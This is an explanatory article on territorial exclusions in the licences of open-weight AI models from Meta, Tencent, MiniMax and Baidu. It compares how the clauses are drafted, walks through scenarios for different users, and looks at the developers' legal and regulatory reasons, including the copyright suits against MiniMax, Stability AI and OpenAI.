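# Territorial licence restrictions on released AI model weights

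## Open weights, licences and territory

On 3 August 2026 MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, published the weights of its video model H3 on Hugging Face, where anyone can download them. The public licence excludes the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. People in those places need individual permission from MiniMax to run the model themselves. The paid service, which runs the model on MiniMax's own servers, remains available worldwide, according to the company's *Q&A About License*. On 10 November MiniMax released an image model, H3-Image, with the same four exclusions, as EconoTimes reported in *MiniMax H3-Image License Restricts Use Across Four Markets* (2026).

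A territorial restriction is a licence term that withholds rights from certain people or uses because of their connection to a place. Meta and Tencent have published models under such terms. Copyright owners have long sold rights country by country, but restricting models this way conflicts with the meaning of "open" in software, because the programmers who defined it wrote rules against excluding anyone.

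### What holding the weights permits

An AI model turns a request into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and turns the result into text, pictures or sound. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, which it learned in training. H3 has 33 billion of them, according to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking*. Anyone who has the weights and the code can run and change the model without contacting the developer.

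With hosted access, the weights stay on the host's machines. The user sends a request over the internet, through a web page or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another), and receives only the output. The host can refuse a request, filter the output, replace the model or switch it off.

Someone who holds the weights avoids these limits. The model runs offline, so a film studio can use it on unreleased footage without the footage leaving the building. H3 runs on an RTX 3060, a graphics card for home computers, according to *MiniMax H3 Day-0 Support in ComfyUI* (Rob and Rolland, 2026), a post from the makers of ComfyUI, a program for running image and video models. The copy also stays the same, so a researcher can repeat an experiment on it a year later, and a company can keep using the version it tested. The holder can also record the intermediate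 numbers the model computes, alter some of them and see what changes, which isn't possible through a service that returns only a finished video.

The host of a closed model can correct a fault for every user at once, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. The developer also cannot take the weights back, because even if Hugging Face deletes its copy, anyone who kept one can pass it on. MiniMax gives this loss of control as its reason for treating the weights and the paid service differently.

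Holders can also change the model. Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a smaller set of new examples, which shifts its weights towards a particular task or style. H3's users can do this with their own footage or characters. Fine-tuning a large model in full is expensive, so many people instead keep the original weights fixed and train a small correction to add to them, called a low-rank adapter (often called a LoRA). If one layer's weights form a table *W* of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the adapter might consist of a table *B* with only 8 columns and a table *A* with only 8 rows. The model then computes with *W* + *BA*, and only 65,536 numbers need training instead of 16.8 million. The adapter is a small file that its maker can share separately, but it doesn't work without the base model.

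Quantisation stores each weight less precisely to save memory. H3's 33 billion weights take up about 66 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 17 at 4 bits, with some loss of quality. Distillation trains one model to imitate the outputs of another, usually to get a smaller or faster model. It can work without the other model's weights, since outputs from a hosted service can be used for training.

The published files may not include the whole product. The Decoder reports that MiniMax withheld the module that produces H3's highest resolution and a component that prepares prompts, which limits local copies to 768p. The public version is also distilled, and one Hugging Face user wrote in *Any plans to release a non-distilled base model for training?* that many people were finding it extremely difficult to fine-tune it or train adapters on new concepts. Comfy, the company behind ComfyUI, resells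 MiniMax's commercial licences, and its *MiniMax commercial licensing* (2026) lists undistilled weights as part of an annual enterprise agreement.

### What a licence does

Having a file does not by itself give someone the right to use it. Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute it, and a licence is the owner's permission for others to do some of those things. Downloading weights involves copying them, fine-tuning arguably involves adapting them, and posting the result online involves distributing it. Each act needs permission, at least if copyright protects weights, which courts have yet to settle.

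The owner can attach conditions unrelated to territory. According to The Decoder, H3's licence permits commercial use only by companies with less than $20 million in revenue. Comfy tells anyone who runs H3 locally for commercial work to get a paid licence, and mentions no revenue threshold for that model. It is therefore unclear from these two accounts whether a small firm has to pay.

A copyright permission, unlike a contract, needs no agreement from the person who receives it. The owner sets out what people may do, and anyone who copies or adapts the work beyond those limits infringes the copyright, even without having read the terms. A contract binds only the parties who have agreed to it, but it can restrict conduct that copyright does not, such as using a model's output in political advertising. In English and American law, the usual remedy for breach of contract is money for the loss,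 while a copyright owner can often also get a court order to stop the infringement.

Model licences are generally written as both copyright permissions and contracts. An earlier MiniMax licence, for the language model MiniMax-Text-01, grants permission worldwide. It also uses contract language, defining "you" as someone old enough to give legal consent and with authority to bind an employer. The difference between a permission and a contract matters in excluded territories, where the public licence grants no rights. A person there who copies the weights from a third party's site has no permission and so may infringe the copyright. If that person never agreed to any terms, however, they have not breached a contract.

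Copyright is also territorial. Each country's law creates its own copyright, which governs acts within that country, and the Berne Convention of 1886 requires its members to protect foreign authors as they protect their own. The owner of a novel or film therefore holds, in effect, a set of national rights and can deal with each one separately. A novelist may sell the British rights to one publisher and the North American rights to another, and a film producer may license a distributor for Germany without yet having one for Japan.

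By those standards, a licence that covers most of the world but omits four markets is ordinary. Publishers divide rights by territory so that they can sell them in every market, whereas MiniMax leaves four markets out of a public licence so that it can vet each user there before granting permission.

### The open-source rule against exclusion

Open-source software developed from the opposite assumption. According to Young's *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* (2026), the free software movement of the 1980s and 1990s held that users had a right to run a program, study and modify it, and pass on copies, modified or not. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that approves licences as open source, turned these ideals into ten criteria. Criterion 5 in the Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) reads: "The license must not discriminate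 against any person or group of persons."

The rule does not mention countries, but the Initiative's own annotation, though not formally part of the definition, makes it hard to argue that a limit on where people run a model discriminates against nobody. The annotation's example is export law. Some countries, including the United States, restrict the export of certain software, and an open-source licence may remind users to obey such laws but may not include the restrictions in its own terms. Linux Today's *The APSL and Export Controls*, an older essay on a licence from Apple, gives a reason for this distinction. Authors can obey a discriminatory law themselves without helping a government enforce it against others, but they do help if they copy the law into a licence.

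Territorial restrictions are also hard to reconcile with Rule 7, which requires that the rights apply to everyone who receives a copy, without their having to accept an additional licence. MiniMax asks people in the four excluded territories to apply for such a licence.

Version 2 of the GNU General Public License (1991), one of the best-known open-source licences, contains a geographical clause. If patents or copyrighted interfaces restrict a program's distribution or use in certain countries, section 8 allows the original copyright holder to exclude those countries, so that people may distribute the program only in and among the remaining ones.

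This narrow exception applies only where patents or copyrighted interfaces already restrict the program, so a developer's worry about AI regulation would not qualify. It also limits only distribution; the licence does not restrict running the program. Version 3, from 2007, dropped the clause. The GPL is therefore a precedent for naming countries in an open-source licence, but weak support for a licence that bars people in those countries from using a model.

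Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models and promotes the models as open source. The Open Source Initiative applied its rules to Llama 2 in a post titled *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, objecting that Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". Llama 2's licence already prohibited some uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence. The objection at that point did not involve the European Union.

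The Initiative found later versions worse. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, it wrote that Llama 3.x failed rule 5 and rule 6, which bars limits on the field of use, and denied users the freedom to run the model for any purpose. It added that the newer licences excluded people in the European Union "without explanation".

That last charge is a little too broad. The Llama 4 terms that a commenter quoted on the Open Source Initiative's forum withhold rights only in the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Llama 3.2's exclusion had the same limit. But rule 5 has no exception for small exclusions, so the narrower scope does not make Llama open source.

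"Open-weight" is the accurate term for both Llama and H3. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters, or weights, are publicly available for download. It adds that most frontier models called open source come without their training data or training pipeline. Even under the freest licence, such a release would not meet the Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI, which also requires the training code and detailed information about the data. Not everyone accepts that definition as the standard, and *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) found no settled consensus on how open-source principles apply to weights. "Open-weight" avoids the dispute because it describes only what the public can download.

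The term "open-weight" does not specify who may use the download. H3 counts as an open-weight model even in Paris or Seoul, where its public licence grants no rights. One user complained in a comment posted under MiniMax's licence Q&A that publicly accessible weights "are not meaningfully open" if many of the developers who saw them advertised cannot legally use them. This is a fair complaint about the advertising and a reason to read the licence before relying on the label.

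*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted 162 types of licence on Hugging Face. Among the top 500 models in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 61.4% had permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0 and MIT, neither of which excludes any country. Another 17.8% had custom licences with an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses that the licence incorporates by reference. Llama's licence is one of these. Developers write the terms of custom licences themselves, so they can add a territorial restriction.

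## How the clauses define who and where is excluded

Developers have written territorial restrictions in two ways. Meta uses a party-based test, under which its licence gives no rights to people who live in the excluded territory or to companies with their main place of business there. Tencent, MiniMax and Baidu use place-based tests. Tencent's licence, for example, bars everyone from running, changing, distributing or displaying the model in the excluded territory. An engineer who lives in Lyon therefore has no rights to Meta's Llama 4 while visiting Tokyo, but may run Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0 there. An engineer who lives in Chicago may run Llama 4 while visiting Lyon, but not Hunyuan Image 3.0.

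### Meta's party-based test

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) sets out its territorial restriction in two sentences after a list of forbidden uses. The first withholds the rights in section 1(a) of the licence, for the multimodal models, from "an individual domiciled in" the European Union and from any company with its principal place of business there. Section 1(a) covers using, copying, distributing and modifying the models and making derivative works from them, so an excluded user has no rights left. The second sentence lifts the restriction for "end users of a product or service that incorporates" the models. Someone in Madrid may therefore use a photo app built on Llama 4, but may not download the model and build the app.

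The exclusion covers only multimodal models, a limit that helped EU users more in 2024 than it does now. Llama 3.2, which Meta released in September 2024, came in two text-only sizes and two that also read images, and a firm in the EU could use the text-only ones. Llama 3.3 handled only text, so the same clause in its policy excluded nobody. Both of the Llama 4 models that Meta released, Scout and Maverick, read images. A firm in the EU has no rights in either, even if it only wants to process text, because the clause depends on what the model can do.

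The clause mentions neither derivative models nor outputs. A fine-tuned copy of Llama 4 still contains Meta's weights, so a firm in the EU lacks the rights to run it, as it does for the original. Section 1(a) concerns Meta's own materials, so a company that holds the rights may publish the model's outputs anywhere, including in the EU.

In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta explains how the test works for businesses with staff or customers both inside and outside the EU. A company with its principal place of business outside the EU may have developers in its EU office work on the multimodal models, and may sell the resulting product to customers in the EU, who may use it. Someone who lives in the EU but works directly for such a company may use the models for that job, but not for a private project. If a non-EU company belongs to the same group as an EU company, the non-EU company has the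 rights, even if it is the EU company's subsidiary. The EU company may not take part in development or distribution.

The EU exclusion appears only in the acceptable use policy. Section 1(a) of Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) grants a "non-exclusive, worldwide" licence to "you", defined broadly enough to include almost any adult or organisation. Users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) or Switzerland contract with a separate company, Meta Platforms Ireland Limited. Someone in Paris who read only this agreement would conclude that Meta's Irish company had licensed Llama 4 to them. The exclusion applies to them because section 1(b)(iv) requires users to follow the policy and incorporates it by reference, which makes its text part of the agreement. A Norwegian or Swiss company also contracts with the Irish company but keeps its rights,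 because the exclusion covers only the EU.

The worldwide grant can be reconciled with the exclusion if "worldwide" describes where a licensee may use the models and the policy determines who can be a licensee. Meta reads the terms this way in its FAQ, under which a Canadian company may use Llama 4 anywhere, including in its Paris office. But the drafting is awkward, because Section 1(b)(iv) brings in the policy as a set of rules for "your use" of the models, while the exclusion takes back the permission to use them at all. The licence does not specify which document prevails if the two conflict. Meta also keeps the policy online and directs readers there for the "most recent copy", so it could change the exclusion without issuing a new licence. It is unclear whether a later version would bind someone who had accepted an earlier one.

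Several of the policy's terms also lack definitions. The exclusion covers individuals and companies, but people wouldn't ordinarily call a public university or a city council either one. Meta invites academic institutions and government agencies to contact it if its terms prohibit what they want to do, but doesn't specify whether the EU clause applies to them. "Domiciled" is harder to apply than "resident" because California law governs the licence, and in American law a person's domicile is roughly the permanent home to which they intend to return. A Dutch student spending two years in Boston may therefore still be domiciled in the Netherlands and have no rights in Llama 4.

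The policy doesn't define "end user" either. Someone using an app on their phone is clearly an end user, but the text is unclear about a start-up in Paris that builds its own app on answers from a copy of Llama 4 on an American company's servers. The start-up could fall under the exception, because it is a customer of a service that incorporates the model, or under the restriction, because it is developing a product with the model, which the policy bars EU companies from doing.

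### Tencent's place-based test

Tencent (2025) opens the licence for Hunyuan Image 3.0 with a sentence in capitals, declaring that the agreement does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. The clauses that follow repeat the restriction at each step:

- Section 1 defines the "Territory" as the whole world except those three places.
- Section 2 grants the right to use, copy, distribute and modify the model "for the Territory only".
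- Section 3 lets users pass the model on to others "exclusively in the Territory".
- Clause 5(c) forbids using, copying, modifying, distributing or displaying the model or its outputs outside the Territory, and describes any such use as "unlicensed and unauthorized".
- The acceptable use policy, an exhibit to the licence, lists 20 forbidden uses. The first is use "Outside the Territory", ahead of breaking the law.

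Hunyuan's territorial exclusion does not depend on the user's nationality or the location of its head office. A company may use the model in Morocco but not in France, whether the company is French or Moroccan.

Distribution appears to include hosting. Clause 3(d) requires a notice file with all distributions "other than through a Hosted Service", and the exception would be pointless unless offering the model through an API counted as distribution. A company that ran Hunyuan on its own servers in Singapore would therefore break the licence by taking on customers in Germany, even though the weights never left Singapore. Meta's terms have an exception for end users, so a Singapore company may serve German customers, but Tencent's licence has no equivalent. People who receive Tencent's model inside a finished product are exempt from the conditions in section 3, such as having to give others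 a copy of the agreement, but clause 5(c) still applies to them.

The restriction also covers derivative models. Tencent defines these to include modified versions of Hunyuan and any other model trained on its weights or outputs to perform similarly. A small model distilled from Hunyuan's pictures would count, even if it contained none of Hunyuan's weights. Someone who fine-tunes Hunyuan owns the changes and may publish the new model under different terms, but those terms must comply with the territorial restriction.

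Clause 5(c) is broadest in its coverage of outputs. A company that makes a poster with Hunyuan in Singapore is not allowed to display it in Seoul. Yet elsewhere in the licence Tencent "claims no rights in Outputs You generate". If Tencent has no rights in the poster, the ban on displaying it can hardly rest on copyright. It looks more like a contractual promise, which only the licensee has made. The licence defines "You" as someone who exercises its rights or uses the model, which does not obviously include someone who only receives a picture. If the company sold the poster to a Korean magazine for display there, the company would be in breach, but the magazine probably would not be bound by the licence.

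The terms that licensees must pass on to their own users have a related gap. Clause 5(a) requires licensees to include the restrictions in 5(a) and 5(b) in any agreement covering use of the model. These restrictions include the ban on using the model or its derivatives outside the Territory, because 5(a) incorporates the acceptable use policy. But the requirement doesn't cover 5(c), the only clause that bans taking outputs outside the Territory. Licensees must give their customers a copy of the whole agreement, but apparently don't have to make them promise to keep outputs out of Korea.

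If the opening sentence means that the agreement does not apply in the EU, someone who downloads the model in Paris gets no permission from it. It is then hard to see how the agreement could bind that person to clause 5(c). The clause makes better sense for someone who accepted the terms in Singapore and later took the model, or a picture, to Paris.

Some of these gaps may be oversights, because Tencent seems to have carried parts of the text over from earlier releases. The definition of the model names Hunyuan Image 2.1 but links to version 3.0, and the acceptable use policy is dated November 2024, almost eleven months before the model came out.

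### MiniMax and Baidu

MiniMax's licence for H3 has the same structure but adds the United States to the excluded territories. Shinku, a user from outside the US, quoted the licence's definition of "Excluded Territories" in a post on the model's Hugging Face page, *People in the United States of America can't use this model*. Shinku thought H3 was probably the first model to be off limits in the US.

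Atlas Cloud's *MiniMax H3 Commercial Use License* reproduces the main prohibition, clause V.4, which says users may not "use, reproduce, modify, distribute, or display" the model or its outputs "outside the Applicable Territory". That territory is everywhere except the excluded places. Apart from the names, the clause is almost identical to Tencent's clause 5(c). MiniMax also lists use outside the territory first among its forbidden uses.

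Atlas Cloud sells hosted access to H3, so it benefits if self-hosting looks risky. Still, its reading of V.4 follows from the clause's wording. Under that reading, a studio that renders an advertisement in Singapore may not show it in Berlin. Atlas Cloud also reports that clause V.2 makes licensees bind their downstream users to the protections in section V, which contains V.4. If so, a licensee's customers would also have to promise to keep outputs out of the four markets, and MiniMax has closed the gap in Tencent's terms.

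MiniMax has confused matters by describing a restriction on places as if it were a restriction on users. In its Q&A, it invites "US-based persons" and "persons based in these regions" to apply for a licence. That wording suggests an American company might need permission wherever it ran H3, but V.4 would let the company run it in Canada. The Q&A also doesn't clarify how the restriction applies to outputs. In the discussion below it, someone asked whether users in the excluded territories needed a formal licence just to post research outputs, but the reply did not answer that question.

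The H3-Image licence also appears to restrict people by where they use the model, since EconoTimes describes it as limiting the territories where use is allowed.

Baidu, the Chinese search company, released the language model Ernie 5.5 Flash Base on 5 November 2026 under a licence it wrote itself, which TrustList's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) lists as the ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base Model License Agreement v1.0. The licence excludes South Korea, the EU and the UK, according to 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 중국 AI에 내준 안방…한국 이용 제한 현실로*, an article for ZDNet Korea. Clause 5.3 prohibits using, modifying, distributing or displaying the original model, derivative models or outputs outside the permitted territory.

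Whether the licence covers derivatives is especially important for this model, because few people will use it unmodified. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) describes it as a starting point for further training. The weights come from the end of pre-training, the first and longest stage, before the training that teaches a language model to follow instructions. Suppose a company in Osaka fine-tunes it into a customer-service chatbot. If clause 5.3 covers a derivative's outputs as well as the original's, a reply shown to a customer in Busan is an output displayed outside the permitted territory. To comply, the company would have to block visitors from South Korea, the EU and the UK.

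Users have to check the licence of the exact version they download. 김 reports that Tencent excluded South Korea from the preview of its Hy3 model in April 2026, then released the finished model in July under Apache 2.0, which has no territorial limit. Baidu used Apache 2.0 for Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview weeks after releasing the restricted base model.

| Model | Released | Excluded places | Test | Covers derivatives? | Covers outputs? | Exceptions |
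|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (image-reading models) | September 2024 | EU | Party-based | Not mentioned, but they contain Meta's weights | No | End users of products and services; EU staff of non-EU companies |
| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | EU | Party-based | Not mentioned, but they contain Meta's weights | No | Same as Llama 3.2 |
| Hunyuan Image 3.0 | 28 September 2025 | EU, UK, South Korea | Place-based | Yes, including distilled models | Yes | None for the excluded places |
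| MiniMax H3 | 3 August 2026 | EU, UK, South Korea, US | Place-based, though MiniMax's Q&A refers to where persons are based | Yes | Yes | Separate authorisation on application |
| Ernie 5.5 Flash Base | 5 November 2026 | EU, UK, South Korea | Place-based | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| MiniMax H3-Image | 10 November 2026 | EU, UK, South Korea, US | Place-based | Not reported | Not reported | None reported |

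### Four users under four licences

A start-up in Paris that wants to download a model and build on it has no rights at its own office in Llama 4, Hunyuan Image 3.0, H3 or Ernie 5.5 Flash Base. Renting a server in Switzerland would not give it rights in Llama 4, because its principal place of business would still be Paris. Registering the company in Delaware while everyone still worked in Paris would probably fail for the same reason. A subsidiary with its principal place of business outside the EU would have the rights, but the Paris company could not take part in development or distribution, so this would not help a start-up whose engineers all live in Paris.

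The start-up could do more under the place-based licences. It could send two engineers to Geneva to fine-tune Hunyuan or Ernie and sell the results to Swiss customers, as long as neither the model nor its outputs came back to France. Clause V.4 would allow the same with H3, though MiniMax might disagree, since it invites "persons based in" the EU to apply for a licence.

Meta allows staff in a US company's Berlin office to develop with Llama 4 if they work for the US company itself. If they work for a German subsidiary, the licence grants the subsidiary no rights, because its principal place of business is in the EU.

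The legal form of the Berlin office makes no difference under the Hunyuan or Ernie licence. The company may use either model in the United States but not in Germany, and it may not offer Hunyuan to German customers, even from American servers. H3's licence excludes both offices. The company could run H3 from a third office in Toronto under clause V.4, but under the Q&A's wording it might still count as a "US-based" person and have to apply.

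Suppose a studio in Singapore, which has rights under all four licences, makes an animated film. It uses Hunyuan to draw the backgrounds, H3 to animate the characters, a fine-tuned version of Ernie to write the dialogue, and Llama 4 to write a summary for the programme. The studio may do all of this in Singapore. If it then shows the film at a festival in Munich, it displays the outputs of Hunyuan, H3 and Ernie in an excluded territory, which breaches all three licences. Only the Llama summary can be used freely in Munich. A commercial licence from Comfy might allow the studio to show H3's part there, since Comfy offers "full commercial rights to your outputs" and describes its licences as available globally.

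The licences are less clear about work that people have changed. An artist might paint over most of a Hunyuan background before the festival. Tencent defines an output as content that results from using the model, but doesn't specify how much human change would make it something else. The licence also doesn't define "display", so if the studio posts a clip online from Singapore and someone in Munich watches it, it is unclear whether the studio has displayed it in Germany or only in Singapore.

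An engineer in Seoul who rents a server in Japan can use Llama 4, since Meta excludes only the EU. The licences from Tencent, MiniMax and Baidu exclude South Korea, so for them it matters where a "use" takes place. The engineer is within the permitted territory if use happens at the server in Japan, where the weights are stored, copied and run, but outside it if use happens where the person types the request. Tencent's licence doesn't specify which reading applies, and the MiniMax and Baidu clauses use similar verbs.

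The engineer has a weaker case under the bans on displaying outputs. Clause 5(c) forbids displaying Hunyuan's pictures in South Korea, and a picture on a screen in Seoul is displayed there wherever the server is. The engineer would have a better case if they only fine-tuned the model on the Japanese server, for a client in Japan, and never looked at its pictures in Seoul. Working from Osaka would remove the doubt for Hunyuan and Ernie, but some would remain for H3 because the Q&A refers to where a person is based.

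## Why developers exclude particular jurisdictions

Meta has blamed European regulators for its decision to exclude the EU. MiniMax has cited a lawsuit in the United States and unsettled rules on generated video in the EU, the UK and South Korea. Tencent and Baidu appear to have given no reason, so their motives can only be inferred. An official at KOSA, a South Korean software industry association, told 김 that the companies' intentions were hard to judge because they had not disclosed why they excluded Korea.

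### Meta's dispute with European privacy regulators

In July 2024, two months before it released Llama 3.2, Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal model from the EU "due to the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios reported the statement in *Meta won't bring future multimodal AI models to EU* and attributed the decision to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

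That May, Meta had announced plans to start training its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts in June. It sent users in the EU more than 2 billion notifications offering a way to opt out. Data-protection authorities in 11 EU countries objected, including Ireland's, Meta's lead privacy regulator in Europe, according to *Meta Withholds Models From Europe*. Regulators ordered a pause in June and sent Meta dozens of questions a couple of weeks later. Meta complained that it had briefed them months in advance and heard little back, and that Google and OpenAI were already training on European data.

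Meta did not exclude the UK, which has a nearly identical privacy law. A Meta representative told Axios that regulators in the EU were taking much longer than others to interpret existing law. Meta was therefore objecting more to how regulators applied the GDPR than to its wording.

In April 2025 Meta announced that it would go ahead with training on public posts and comments by adults in the EU. It began on 27 May, four days after a Cologne court refused a German consumer group's request for an injunction. Llama 4 had come out seven weeks before the training began, still with the EU exclusion, so it is impossible to tell from its licence whether Meta would have dropped the clause once the dispute eased.

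It is also unclear why a dispute over training data should lead to a ban on downloads. The regulators objected to Meta collecting Europeans' posts, but that would not obviously have made a model trained without those posts unlawful in Europe. The plan covered text as well as pictures, yet Meta released the text-only Llama 3.1 in the EU that same July. Photographs may raise harder privacy problems because they show the faces of people who never opened an account, but neither report attributes that argument to Meta.

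Meta gave a different explanation for Llama 4. The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama-4 models, leaves EU out in the cold* reported that Meta cited "regulatory uncertainties" surrounding the EU AI Act, a law that Axios had specifically ruled out as the cause nine months earlier. The new explanation doesn't account for the focus on multimodal models either, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models also apply to text-only models.

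### The studios' suit against MiniMax

MiniMax gives a more specific reason for excluding the United States, citing "ongoing generative video copyright litigation with major Hollywood studios" in its Q&A. Disney and 11 other plaintiffs, including companies belonging to Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery, filed the suit on 16 September 2025, according to *US Court Allows Copyright Case Against MiniMax to Proceed* (Miller, 2026).

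The suit concerns Hailuo AI, a hosted service that generates images and short videos from text prompts. The studios allege that MiniMax trained it on their films and that it produces close copies of their characters. They also object to its advertising, which called Hailuo a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and used generated images of their superheroes. They seek up to $150,000 for each infringed work and a permanent injunction, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Disney v MiniMax Motions Dismiss 2026*.

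On 22 May 2026 Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. refused to dismiss the case, according to MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026). At that stage an American judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides whether they would amount to infringement, so the ruling does not establish that MiniMax infringed any copyright. *中 미니맥스, 최신 영상 AI 모델 'H3' 韓·美·EU 사용 제한* (박, 2026) reported that the case was proceeding on the merits in August.

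MiniMax still sells hosted access in the United States despite the suit, but the suit gives it a reason to withhold the weights. It can block a request for Darth Vader on its own servers, but not on a downloaded copy. It would also find it hard to obey an injunction that covered weights already on other people's computers. And the court held that the studios had adequately alleged that MiniMax encouraged its users to infringe, so giving those users a copy of a newer model that MiniMax can't control would give the studios more conduct to cite.

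The exclusion gives MiniMax less protection against being sued at all. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) explains that the court based its jurisdiction on MiniMax's application to register its name as a trademark in the United States. A licence that excludes American users does not remove that basis for jurisdiction.

MiniMax gives vaguer reasons for excluding the other three markets. It says rules on generated video are still developing in the areas of real people's likenesses, copyright, content safety and "responsible deployment", but names no rule that H3 would break. It considered waiting until the law was clear everywhere, but decided to release the weights with exclusions it describes as "not yet" rather than "not ever".

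### Whether the weights contain copies

Copyright may give developers a reason to withhold weights from a country even if nobody there misuses them. Training involves copying works, and the law of the country where the training takes place normally governs that copying. A developer that trains a model in Shanghai and keeps it there has made no copy in Germany. But if the weights contain copies of protected works, each download in Germany makes another copy there, and the developer that offered the file may be liable under German law.

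In November 2025 courts in London and Munich, a week apart, reached opposite results on whether a model contained such copies.

The London case began when Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, the developer of the image model Stable Diffusion. One of Getty's claims relied on a British rule against importing an "infringing copy" of a work, which the statute defines to include an imported article if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty conceded that the finished model did not store its photographs, but argued that the model met this definition because making it required copying them. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" can be intangible, such as a model. But she held that an article cannot be an infringing copy if it has never contained a copy (Popple and Acton, 2026).

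Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) recounts that the judgment compared about 220 terabytes of training data with 3.44 gigabytes of weights. The weights are about 64,000 times smaller, so they cannot hold every picture. They could still hold a few, and the judge accepted that a model can memorise material that appears many times in its training data. Getty had not alleged that this happened to any of its photographs.

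Memorisation was the central issue in Munich, where GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine German authors. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in answer to simple requests. The court ruled out coincidence because the songs were too long and complex, and concluded that the models contained the lyrics. OpenAI argued that its models only reflect patterns learned from all the training data, but the court considered this irrelevant because users could extract the lyrics. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on any infrastructure in Germany, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

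The two courts disagreed less than their results suggest, because both treated the presence of a copy in the model as decisive and only GEMA offered evidence of one. Taylor Wessing also attributes the different outcomes mainly to evidence. For a developer deciding where to publish weights, the risk under the Munich approach depends on what the particular model has memorised. Memorisation is hard to rule out in a model trained on billions of items.

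OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, as MME (2026) reported, and the case is pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. Getty's appeal was due to be heard by the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Popple and Acton note that the court usually rules one to two months after a hearing.

The British appeal matters more for downloads. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that if Getty wins, weights trained abroad on unlicensed works could count as infringing copies in the UK, even if the model memorised none of them. Popple and Acton observe that Stability brings its weights into the UK only with the downloadable version. The web version keeps them on foreign servers, so Stability could presumably avoid this liability by offering only hosted access. A developer worried about the appeal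 would therefore have good reason to sell the service and withhold the weights, as MiniMax does in the UK.

Hosting offers less protection in Germany. On 31 July 2026 the same Munich chamber ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, an American company that hosts a music generator. It found that two versions of Suno's model had memorised protected compositions, although GEMA needed up to 176 prompts to extract one of them, according to SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026). The court also held Suno responsible for the outputs and ordered it to stop offering that model in Germany, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case*. The judgment is not final. An adviser to the EU's highest court has also suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini models reproduce news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

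Neither Meta nor MiniMax cited the Getty or GEMA cases when explaining its exclusions. A licence term would also be a weak defence against such copyright claims, because it does not stop anyone in Germany from downloading the weights. At best, the developer could argue that it never meant to supply the model there.

### How the reasons fit the releases

MiniMax's 2026 releases fit its stated reasons fairly well. In mid-August, between the releases of H3 and H3-Image, it published the weights of its music model, Music 3, under a licence with no territorial exclusion. The studios are suing over pictures and video, and an image model can produce a real person's likeness or a Disney character as readily as a video model can.

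MiniMax's handling of Music 3 is hard to explain by a broader fear of copyright claims. It released the model about two weeks after the Suno ruling, in which a German court ordered that company to stop offering a music model. A developer mainly worried about European copyright law would have excluded the EU from the music model first. MiniMax seems to have responded to the lawsuit against it and to rules on video, and accepted the risk that GEMA might sue it too.

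Rules on generated video cannot explain the exclusions in Tencent's Hy3 Preview or Baidu's Ernie 5.5 Flash Base, because both are language models. Both companies also soon released a closely related model under Apache 2.0. If Tencent feared liability in South Korea when it released the preview in April, it should have been at least as worried about the finished Hy3 in July. Baidu's lawyers, however, may have been more concerned about Ernie 5.5 Flash Base because a base model has not yet been trained to refuse harmful requests, though Baidu hasn't offered that explanation.

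Some of these exclusions may have been copied from earlier licences rather than chosen for the particular model. The Baidu and MiniMax clauses closely resemble the one in Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0 licence, which contains text left over from earlier releases. A company in a hurry may reuse an old licence with its list of countries, then choose Apache 2.0 for the next model once someone has considered the question. This is speculation, but it would explain the quick reversals without any change in the law. The KOSA official similarly thought Korean companies should worry less about a general tightening by Chinese developers than about terms that change from one model to the next.

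### Caution, pressure or sales

Legal caution explains most of what MiniMax has done and at least part of what Meta has done. A company can have reason to add an exclusion clause without believing that publishing the weights would be unlawful, because adding the clause is easy and a lawsuit or an investigation could be very expensive. But caution doesn't explain why Tencent and Baidu gave up the protection so quickly, unless their lawyers finished a review in the meantime.

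Developers may also exclude a place to put pressure on its regulators. Meta is the most likely example. It announced its decision through the press before releasing the model, blamed European regulators by name and contrasted them with the UK's. It had also withdrawn generative AI models from Brazil after that country's privacy authority struck down part of its data policy. The Decoder suggested that Meta was pushing for clearer guidance or weaker rules. Meta's legal concern may still have been real, since a company can use a real legal problem to lobby. This motive is unlikely for Tencent or Baidu, because a regulator can respond to pressure only if it knows what the company wants. MiniMax published its reasons but asked for no particular change in the law.

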